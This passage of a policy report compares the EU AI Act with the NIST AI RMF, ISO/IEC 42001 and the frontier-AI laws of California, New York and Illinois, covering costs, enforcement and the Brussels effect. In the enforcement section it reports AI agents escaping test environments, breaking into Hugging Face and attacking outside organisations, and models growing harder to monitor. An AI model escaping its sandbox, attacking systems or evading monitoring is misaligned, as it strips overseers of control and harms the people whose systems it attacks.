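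| Conformity assessment of each system, sometimes by an outside body | Independent assessors optional | Outside audit of the organisation | Weaker: no check of the system against legal requirements |
| Reporting serious incidents to an authority by a deadline | Identify incidents, share information | Communicate incidents | Absent as a duty |
| **Risk assessment** | | | |
| Continuous risk cycle | Map, Measure, Manage | Repeated risk assessment and treatment | Match |
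| Tests against thresholds set in advance | Metrics and the company's own risk tolerance | Verification and validation | Close |
| Rights impact assessment by some deployers | Likelihood and size of each impact | Impact assessment | Close; can cover more organisations |
| Banned uses and a list of high-risk uses | None | None | Absent |

Most of the overlap between US standards and the EU AI Act concerns a company's internal work. The gaps are mainly where the Act entitles someone outside the company to something, such as an explanation for a rejected applicant or a report for a regulator.

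The EU is less far ahead on outside assessment than the table might suggest, because providers of hiring software may assess themselves. A Texas vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may well have had more visits from outside auditors than a European competitor with a CE marking. But those auditors will have examined how the vendor runs its AI work, not whether its hiring product treats applicants fairly. The AI RMF is looser still. It recommends regular assessment by in-house experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors", so a company can follow the recommendation without using an outside assessor.

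NIST hasn't settled even a voluntary version of incident reporting. In its November 2026 bulletin, NIST still listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

Drum found that the AI RMF gives fuller advice than the Act on vetting third parties, such as suppliers of data or pre-trained models. The AI RMF also applies to every AI system, including the large majority that the Act does not regulate.

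### Official comparisons

American and European officials once planned to do much of this comparison together through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which the EU and the US government coordinated policy. The *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) set out their programme on 1 December 2022. The AI Act was then still a proposal and the AI RMF a draft, so both sides could in principle have adjusted their texts.

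The Joint Roadmap planned three expert groups, one each for shared terminology, standards and tools, and risk monitoring. It called for common definitions of words such as "risk", "bias" and "robustness", a public collection of methods for measuring trustworthiness, and a tracker of existing and emerging risks. It also planned compatible tests, but warned that a measure such as accuracy means little unless evaluators know where a system will be used.

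The EU and the US did not try to agree on legal duties. The Joint Roadmap acknowledges that they may differ on who should assess risk, whether a risk management system should be a legal responsibility, and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. These differences account for several of the gaps in the table, which the programme was not meant to close.

The experts did deliver some of the vocabulary, issuing a list of 65 terms in May 2023 and an updated edition in April 2024, when the Council held its last ministerial meeting before the change of US administration. A shared glossary helps people who draft standards, but a company can't use it to tell whether its American paperwork would satisfy a European authority.

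To compare frameworks, companies use crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one framework to the parts of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists those available for the AI RMF. Anyone may submit one if it reflects the AI RMF accurately, maps it to a freely available resource and isn't an advertisement. NIST checks these conditions but does not endorse the other framework or promise that either one fully covers the other.

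Only one crosswalk on the list covers the EU Act. NIST's *Crosswalk*, a two-page draft from January 2023, compares the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI with the vocabulary of the proposed Act and three other documents. For example, it matches the AI RMF's "fair – with harmful bias managed" with the Act's "non-discrimination". The terms correspond, but a provider can't learn from them which tests it must run, what it must record or who may ask to see the results. The draft also predates the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

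NIST has made or listed more substantial crosswalks with other partners. NIST (2023) names alignment with international standards as a top priority, and NIST's list of crosswalks covers several ISO/IEC standards and Japanese, Korean and Singaporean frameworks. The US and Singaporean governments produced the Singapore crosswalk together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. The list has no comparable crosswalk for the Act as adopted, which has left that work to lawyers and independent researchers.

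### An attempt to unify the three frameworks

Dhiman, a technical programme manager in Virginia, published the most systematic recent attempt in August 2026. The paper covers the Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, and is meant to let a company keep one set of controls and one body of evidence for all three.

Dhiman analysed the official texts of the three frameworks, extracted their principles, roles, concepts of risk, types of control and evidence requirements, then matched these across the frameworks and sorted them in two ways. Five "layers" cover the ways the frameworks can differ: their purpose, whom or what they govern, how they understand risk, which controls they use and what evidence they produce. Eight "domains", such as data governance, human oversight and monitoring after release, cover the practical content. Each control is linked to the article, clause or subcategory it came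 from, so when a legislator moves a deadline, a company can find the affected controls without rebuilding everything.

Dhiman finds that all three frameworks agree in five areas: they treat governance as continuous, make risk management central, require or recommend documentation, provide for human oversight, and increasingly address suppliers. Dhiman also reports that many other researchers see transparency as the area where American and European rules could most feasibly converge.

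However, the correspondences are rarely one-to-one. In the Microsoft comparison, one AI RMF subcategory on testing, incidents and information sharing matches nine provisions of the ISO draft. Dhiman argues that such crosswalks also hide differences that no table can remove. The Act regulates systems and the companies that provide or use them, the AI RMF describes a process, and ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation.

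Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not establish conformity with the Act. The Texas vendor could hold a certificate while its software still shortlists far fewer women than comparable men. The certificate shows that the vendor has a procedure for finding and correcting such problems, but not that the procedure worked on this product or that the training data meet Article 10, the Act's provision on data quality. Only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat the certificate as proof of legal compliance, and warns that the mistake could lead to liability.

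The other limit is that the Act and the AI RMF assess risk differently. The Act classifies a system mainly by whether its purpose appears on a list, whereas a company using the AI RMF measures the risk in the setting where it will use the system. The two methods can give opposite results for the same software.

The paper's analysis of these limits is more convincing than its claim that the scheme would reduce duplicated work. Dhiman worked alone, selected the documents and illustrated the scheme with two hypothetical systems. Dhiman acknowledges that no company has yet tested how much duplicated work the scheme removes.

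### When the list and the measurement disagree

One of Dhiman's examples is software that sorts medical scans so that urgent cases reach a radiologist first. The Act classes it as high-risk because it counts as a medical device, even if careful testing shows that little risk remains.

Suppose an American cinema chain hires 35 seasonal workers in Ireland every summer and writes its own software to rank applicants by experience and availability. In a normal year, 40 people apply. A manager interviews all of them within a week, and the chain makes no offers until the interviews are over. The manager uses the ranking only to choose whom to phone first.

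The Act classes the software as high-risk because, like the Texas vendor's, it ranks job applicants. The chain built the software and uses it, so the chain is both provider and deployer. If the chain introduces the software after 2 December 2027, it will have all the duties that apply to high-risk systems, including a conformity assessment.

Now the chain applies the AI RMF. NIST doesn't prescribe a scoring method, so suppose the chain rates likelihood and magnitude from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and has decided in advance to accept any score up to 6. The main danger is that the software unfairly places older applicants near the bottom. The chain considers this quite possible and gives it a 3. But the only consequence is a phone call a few days later, which earns a 1:

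risk = likelihood × magnitude = 3 × 1 = 3

The score is half of what the chain is prepared to tolerate. It accepts the risk, writes down its reasons and moves on.

The following year a factory closes nearby and 300 people apply. The manager makes offers in ranked order until all 35 jobs are filled. The software hasn't changed, but an unfair ranking now keeps people from getting a job. If the chain rates that harm at 4, the score becomes 3 × 4 = 12, twice the chain's limit.

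In the first year, the Act's list of high-risk uses seems clumsy, because the chain has to go through a conformity assessment even though the harm at stake is a late phone call. Dhiman cites several scholars who criticise the Act for taking so little account of measured harm in its risk classes. In the second year, the list seems wiser, because the legal duties were in place before the risk rose and didn't depend on a busy manager noticing that the ranking had begun to matter. Under the AI RMF, the company measures its own risk and chooses both the scale and the limit, although it has an interest in a low score.

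The Act does leave some room for measurement. Once the software is in the high-risk class, the chain still assesses the actual risk under Article 9. Given the low score in the quiet year, it could reasonably conclude that few safeguards are necessary, but it would still have to complete the paperwork.

A contextual assessment can also give a system a higher risk rating than the Act does. The Act's list does not specifically include companion chatbots for lonely teenagers, and the provider of one might have to do little more than disclose that it is an AI. But a contextual assessment that covered what the chatbot might say to a suicidal user could rate it far higher than the cinema's software.

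Dhiman recommends recording the legal and measured verdicts separately, never averaging them or letting a good score override the law. The AI RMF is compatible with this because its first subcategory covers understanding and documenting applicable legal requirements. The cinema chain would enter "high-risk" there before it calculated anything. A company that operates only in the United States has no federal list of high-risk uses to consult, so its own measurement is usually the only verdict unless a state law applies.

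### The revision of the AI RMF

The AI RMF is also changing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction seems to affect at least three subcategories. Two recommend demographically diverse teams, and the third recommends assessing the environmental impact of training and running models. It also appears to cover a whole category under Govern, which begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in a crosswalk published by NIST (2025).

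The neighbouring subcategory on fairness and bias matters more for the comparison with the Act than these passages do. It recommends evaluating both and documenting the results, which makes it the closest American counterpart to the bias tests that the CV-screening vendor would run under the Act. The instruction doesn't mention bias testing, but if NIST interpreted "equity" broadly enough to weaken that subcategory, one of the clearest overlaps would be reduced. Most of the matches in the table will remain if NIST removes only the named subjects.

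Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) remains the one to use, alongside the Generative AI Profile and newer NIST drafts on particular topics. NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, states that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in slides from March 2026 NIST listed the revised framework among its future work. Some websites nevertheless report that the revision is already out. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes its contents, including new material on the security of model supply chains. A company that has rewritten its policies to fit "AI RMF 2.0" should check which document it used.

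## What have the EU rules achieved so far, and have they changed American companies?

It is too early to tell whether the AI Act works for high-risk systems. The duties for hiring software, for example, don't apply until December 2027, so no authority has enforced them and no rejected applicant has benefited from them. The record is a little longer for general-purpose models, whose providers have had duties since August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

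### Why the high-risk rules are late

The standards were supposed to be ready before companies had to comply with the rules. The original deadline of April 2025 would have given companies more than a year to apply the standards before most of the high-risk rules began in August 2026. But the European Parliament records that the European standards bodies missed both that deadline and the extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

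*Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, says about 35 standards need to be written and estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to apply one. On that estimate, even the new timetable looks tight. The duties for listed uses such as hiring begin on 2 December 2027, so a company would need its standard by 2 December 2026 if applying it takes 12 months, or by June 2027 if it takes six.

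The standards are hard to write partly because the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk, and drafters have to turn those words into tests that suit a surgical robot, an exam-scoring program and a loan model. An American body that borrowed the wording would have to do the same work, though it could wait for the Europeans to finish and adopt their tests too.

Member states were also late in naming national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in 2025, it warned that these delays and the missing standards could significantly raise companies' costs. The European Union conceded in the final text that the delays had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

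The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), only six days before the duties for listed uses would have started to apply. The European Parliament (2026) had adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. One parliamentary briefing gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal doesn't support that.

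Some of the other changes are permanent. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support that understanding. The definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk, now excludes functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance. The Commission can also limit particular requirements of the Act for products already covered by safety laws that protect people equally well.

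In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. This is roughly fair for hiring software, since the Texas vendor will face nearly the same duties in 2027 as it would have in 2026. It is less fair for some manufacturers. For example, if a company puts AI into lifts only to shorten waiting times, its software is probably not a safety component under the narrower definition.

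### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate of the Act's cost, €31 billion, is much too high. Mueller, then an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published it in 2021 as what the proposed Act would cost the EU economy over five years.

The figure is based on a study the Commission ordered. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated how much working time each of five requirements from the proposal would take for a single AI product: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The combined cost was about 17% of the investment in the product. Mueller seems to have applied that 17% to all the AI investment expected in the EU between 2021 and 2025.

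CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected within weeks. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) makes two corrections. Suppose European companies invest €100 million in AI. Mueller's method puts the cost of compliance at €17 million. The first correction is to count only high-risk systems, since the five requirements bind no others. The study assumed that these are 10% of the total, so the cost falls to €1.7 million. The second is to subtract the cost of anything companies would do without the Act. If they were already doing half of what it requires, such as testing their systems for accuracy, about €850,000 would remain.

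The first correction alone reduces Mueller's figure from €31 billion to roughly €3.1 billion over five years. The European Commission estimated much less in its own impact assessment, probably because it deducted the cost of what companies already do.

The larger figure has survived anyway. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues for lighter rules for industry, still has it in the headline. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports a newer estimate from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association of technology companies. The estimates differ mainly in what they count:

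| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller | €31 billion over five years | All AI investment, with every company starting from nothing |
| European Commission | €100–500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI | High-risk systems only, at 5–15% of all applications; outside checks cost extra |
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000 once, then €71,400 a year | One company setting up a new quality management system |
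| The Parliament Magazine | €320,000–600,000 at first, then up to €150,000 a year | A firm with 50 workers making AI for a regulated product |
| Digital Watch | About €3.3 billion a year | DIGITALEUROPE's estimate for the whole Act |

The quality management system explains a good deal of the quarrel. Mueller told ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the estimate for small firms included the price of setting one up. Commission staff replied that counting it would be misleading, because most companies that make AI systems already have one. (ITIF is the Center for Data Innovation's parent organisation, just as CEPS was defending its own study, so neither is a neutral referee.)

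Both can be right, about different companies. A maker of medical devices already has a quality management system because other laws require it, but a start-up with eight employees and a hiring tool probably doesn't. If the start-up's annual revenue is €10 million, the CEPS estimate is 1.9% to 3.3% of that revenue. For a company with revenue of €2 billion, the same amount is less than 0.02%. An American vendor that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has paid for much of the work.

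All of these figures are forecasts. The high-risk duties haven't started, so nobody has been able to compare the forecasts with actual costs. The 2021 estimates also describe a draft without the chapter on general-purpose models, so they can't be used to work out what OpenAI or Google spends on compliance. They also leave out the benefits, such as the value of keeping a discriminatory hiring tool off the market, so they can't be used to judge whether the Act is worth its cost.

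### The opposite complaint

Business groups find the Act too burdensome, while critics of its rules for general-purpose models tend to think the rules place too much trust in developers. Stuart Russell and others signed an open letter making this objection. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) illustrates it with examples from OpenAI's published report on GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses a test task, testers can't tell whether it could have carried it out. OpenAI counted every refusal as a success at the task, which assumes the model was capable. This is the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But another developer could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look safer than it is. An official who compared the two scores without knowing how each developer counted refusals would draw the wrong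 conclusion.

OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It released the model anyway and treated the model's alignment, its disposition to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. Better tests wouldn't settle whether that was acceptable, because the answer depends on how much risk someone is willing to take.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make judgements about safety thresholds, and that every developer explain its choice at each one. Lena doesn't think regulators should set the thresholds themselves, because the technology moves too fast. This seems a sensible and fairly cheap improvement. It would make the companies' reports easier to compare, but officials would still need to test some models themselves to know whether the reports are true.

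The two complaints concern different parts of the Act, so the EU could well be asking too much of the cinema chain that ranks its seasonal workers and too little of the few companies that train the most capable models. A legislature elsewhere could copy one part without the other.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrections under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets the procedure. *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) summarises its rules, including how a provider must give technical access to its model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings before a fine. In extreme cases, the Commission can also "restrict,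 withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The European Commission's AI Office has a small staff for the job of enforcing the AI Act. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The staff can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel through which employees of AI companies can report violations.

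In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so the reporting duty brought an incident to the regulator.

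In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that it had sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

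OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). According to Uuk, by November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

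Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It might lose, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models were already on the market, because the exemption covers only what happens before then. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which covers development and internal use. But the Code only shows how to comply with the Act, so it seems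 unlikely to create a duty that the Act doesn't.

The most useful detail for an American reader is probably that the documents companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, and the AI Office had a legal means of asking for more. The US federal testing centre's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it would have had to accept what it was given or appeal to the companies' goodwill. It is not public whether the EU's second round of answers is any better.

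The incidents are limited evidence against the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had been under the systemic-risk duties for almost a year when their agents escaped, but the Commission had no power to enforce those duties at the time. If similar incidents keep happening now that it does, that will be much stronger evidence that the EU's approach doesn't work. So far, the Commission has not used these powers to fine a developer, order a correction or recall a model.

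### When companies apply EU rules everywhere

EU law could change what Americans get from AI companies even if no American institution copies it. Similarly, Apple gave the iPhone a USB-C port worldwide in 2023 because the EU was about to require one and a separate American model would have made little sense. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book. The effect is called *de facto* when companies change their products everywhere and *de jure* when other legislatures copy the rules.

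Bradford gives five conditions for the effect on companies:

- The EU market is too large to give up.
- The EU has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so that whoever meets them can sell anywhere.
- The rules attach to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital.
- Making one product for everyone is cheaper or easier than making a separate one for Europe.

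AI companies meet the first and third conditions fairly clearly. The second is in some doubt because a few dozen people supervise the world's largest technology companies. The fourth holds in that a company with European customers can't avoid the Act by moving its office, but it can still keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama models that process images, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The dispute behind that decision was mainly about privacy law.

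The fifth condition varies from duty to duty, so the Brussels effect can be strong for one article of the Act and absent for another. If the Texas vendor finds that its software shortlists too few women and retrains it, the vendor has no reason to keep the worse version for customers in Ohio, where discrimination is also illegal. American applicants then benefit from a European test. They don't gain the same benefit from the right to an explanation, because the vendor's European customers must explain the software's role to rejected applicants who ask, while its American customers need not change what they do.

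The same is true of general-purpose models. A company trains one model for the whole world because a second training run would be extremely expensive. If it tests that model for dangerous abilities or secures the weights better to satisfy the AI Office, those measures apply to the model used everywhere. But it can limit the "you are talking to an AI" notice to users in Europe and send its confidential report only to the AI Office.

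Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively concluded that both kinds of effect were likely for parts of the EU regime, and thought the *de facto* effect especially likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

Four years later, that prediction cannot yet be judged, because the high-risk rules have not begun to apply. The limited evidence so far comes from general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's original draft.

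### Who signed the Code of Practice

European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most of the large American developers are among them:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer and others, including Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe and Cohere from Canada |
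| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

An older version of the European Commission's list had 28 names. Eight small organisations have since disappeared from it and one has joined, but no large developer has left.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code are still bound by the Act. Meta, which declined, must show in some other way that it fulfils the same legal duties, and so must xAI for transparency and copyright. Signing gives a company a clearer route to compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an overstatement, since Meta declined and is still subject to the same law as everyone else, but companies were under some pressure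 to sign.

Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company changed its behaviour, because several signatories already largely met its terms.

### Did the EU change what these companies do in America?

The companies' own safety frameworks are older than the Code, which appeared in July 2025. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind's came in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The Code's tiers of capability and matching safeguards look a lot like what the companies had already written, so they probably influenced the Code at least as much as it influenced them.

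Meta published a framework in February 2025 and refused to sign the Code five months later, which suggests that a developer doesn't need the Code to have a framework.

These frameworks generally cover a company's models wherever it offers them, so the signatories do apply similar practices in the United States, but they did so before they signed. It is hard to know whether the Code has made those practices stricter, for instance by leading a company to run more tests or wait longer before a release. The detailed evidence would be in the Model Reports, which go to the AI Office and are mostly not published. Since January 2026 California has also required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a change made this year could be a response to either law, or to neither. Martino Lena mentions that Anthropic withheld one model from the UK's AI Security Institute before release and a few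 days later committed to having outside evaluators inside the company, and treats both as matters of corporate discretion.

The influence of EU law is easier to see where companies did not already do what it requires. No US federal law obliged OpenAI to tell a regulator about the Hugging Face break-in, and none obliges a developer to hand over a full account of why it considers a new model safe. EU law requires both, but the information goes to European officials, and American authorities have no right to see it.

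The public summaries of training content are the exception, because people in the United States can read them even though they are published for Europe. EU law has made some new information public this way, but not much yet. Euractiv found that many developers had published very little or nothing at all about their data. In August the Commission wrote to the companies that hadn't filled in the form, among others.

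The evidence that EU rules have changed how American companies label AI-generated content is mixed. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate European code on labelling, according to the European Commission. A company that builds an invisible mark into its image generator may well leave it on for everyone, including users outside the EU. However, Google had been marking images this way since 2023, three years before the EU's labelling duty applied.

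A better test of Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction will be possible after December 2027, when vendors of hiring software must give European customers instructions that state the software's weaknesses. If employers in Texas start to receive the same instructions, although no law in Texas requires it, EU law will be the most likely reason.

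## Have US states adopted EU-style rules?

EU rules can also reach Americans through legislatures that copy them. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models that are much like the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. It used much of the EU AI Act's vocabulary, but the state postponed it and later cut it back. The frontier laws have lasted better, though they probably owe more to AI companies' own safety policies than to the EU.

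### Three laws from one template

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after the governor and lawmakers agreed on amendments. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties under the Illinois law start a year later.

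The states openly copied from each other. New York's lawmakers replaced much of their own text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. Their lists of what a safety framework must cover also differ little. For example, California's law refers to how a developer "approaches" each item, while New York's uses "handles". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template.

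The laws cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased model weights. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own framework.

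A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

The table compares the three state laws with the EU rules, and its EU column combines the Act with the Code of Practice. The California column draws on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the signed law. The New York column draws on the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026). The Illinois column draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, except for the fines and audit date. Those come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins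 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which describes the signed law.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25, or designation by the Commission | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Published framework | Summary, where necessary; full text goes to the AI Office | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
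| Model report | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public, with summaries of risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
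| Regulator's access | Documents on demand, and the model itself | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a register of developers and their owners | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat |

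The state laws give the public more information than the EU rules do, but they give regulators less. Anyone can read a Californian safety framework, except for its trade secrets and security details. In the EU, the AI Office receives the full version and can run its own tests on the model.

The maximum fines also differ widely. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum is €600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. California has even less power over a start-up that trains a very large model but has less than $500 million in revenue. The start-up must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the privacy lawyer Haley Fine points out in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that SB 53 doesn't specify how the state would enforce these duties.

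The incident rules differ in scope as well as in deadlines. All three states mostly count an event as an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in, but it could well have argued that California's definition did not cover the break-in. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

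Illinois goes further than the EU on outside audits. In the version of the bill its senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because the auditor assesses compliance, a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass. The EU's Code instead requires independent experts to test the model itself, with some exceptions.

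None of the three laws recognises compliance with EU rules. Each lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but a report to the EU's AI Office does not count.

### Models that only the EU covers

The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU threshold but reaches only 36% of the states'. Its developer would have the EU's systemic-risk duties but would owe California, New York and Illinois nothing on its account. With the same number of parameters, the developer would reach the states' threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens:

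10^26 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13

The state laws also count computing power spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the developer could cross the threshold after the original training run. To do so, it would need another 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice what it had already used.

This gap affects most of the models near the frontier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's strictest duties reached about six times as many models as the state laws. Both counts are probably too low, because leading developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use.

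In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter Californian bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold and adds the revenue test. The EU can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. A draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the law's scope, but the final version only lets the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature.

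None of these laws covers the Texas vendor of CV-screening software, because it builds on a model that someone else trained. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on others' models. The definitions in the other two states' laws lead to the same result.

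### What the CSIS comparison found

CSIS compared nine texts clause by clause. Six are state bills: the three that became law, the vetoed SB 1047, and unfinished bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the promises that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a legislative proposal that Anthropic published while the states were debating their bills.

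All nine texts include four measures: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the risks of its models, and takes steps to reduce them. Most also protect whistleblowers and require incident reports. None of the newer state bills includes SB 1047's duty to build in a full shutdown capability.

The nine texts differ much more in what they cover. CSIS finds that they agree on how to govern a model but disagree on what to govern. All the state bills include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting with little human control, and most add loss of control. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. It treats environmental damage and serious disruption of infrastructure as reportable harms, well below the states' threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

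This kind of comparison shows whether a measure is present, but less about how binding it is. The Seoul commitments and the EU rules both contain "risk assessment", but a company that breaks its Seoul promise suffers some embarrassment, while one that ignores the EU duty can be fined 3% of its turnover. The report also gives the Illinois incident deadline as 15 days, when it is 72 hours.

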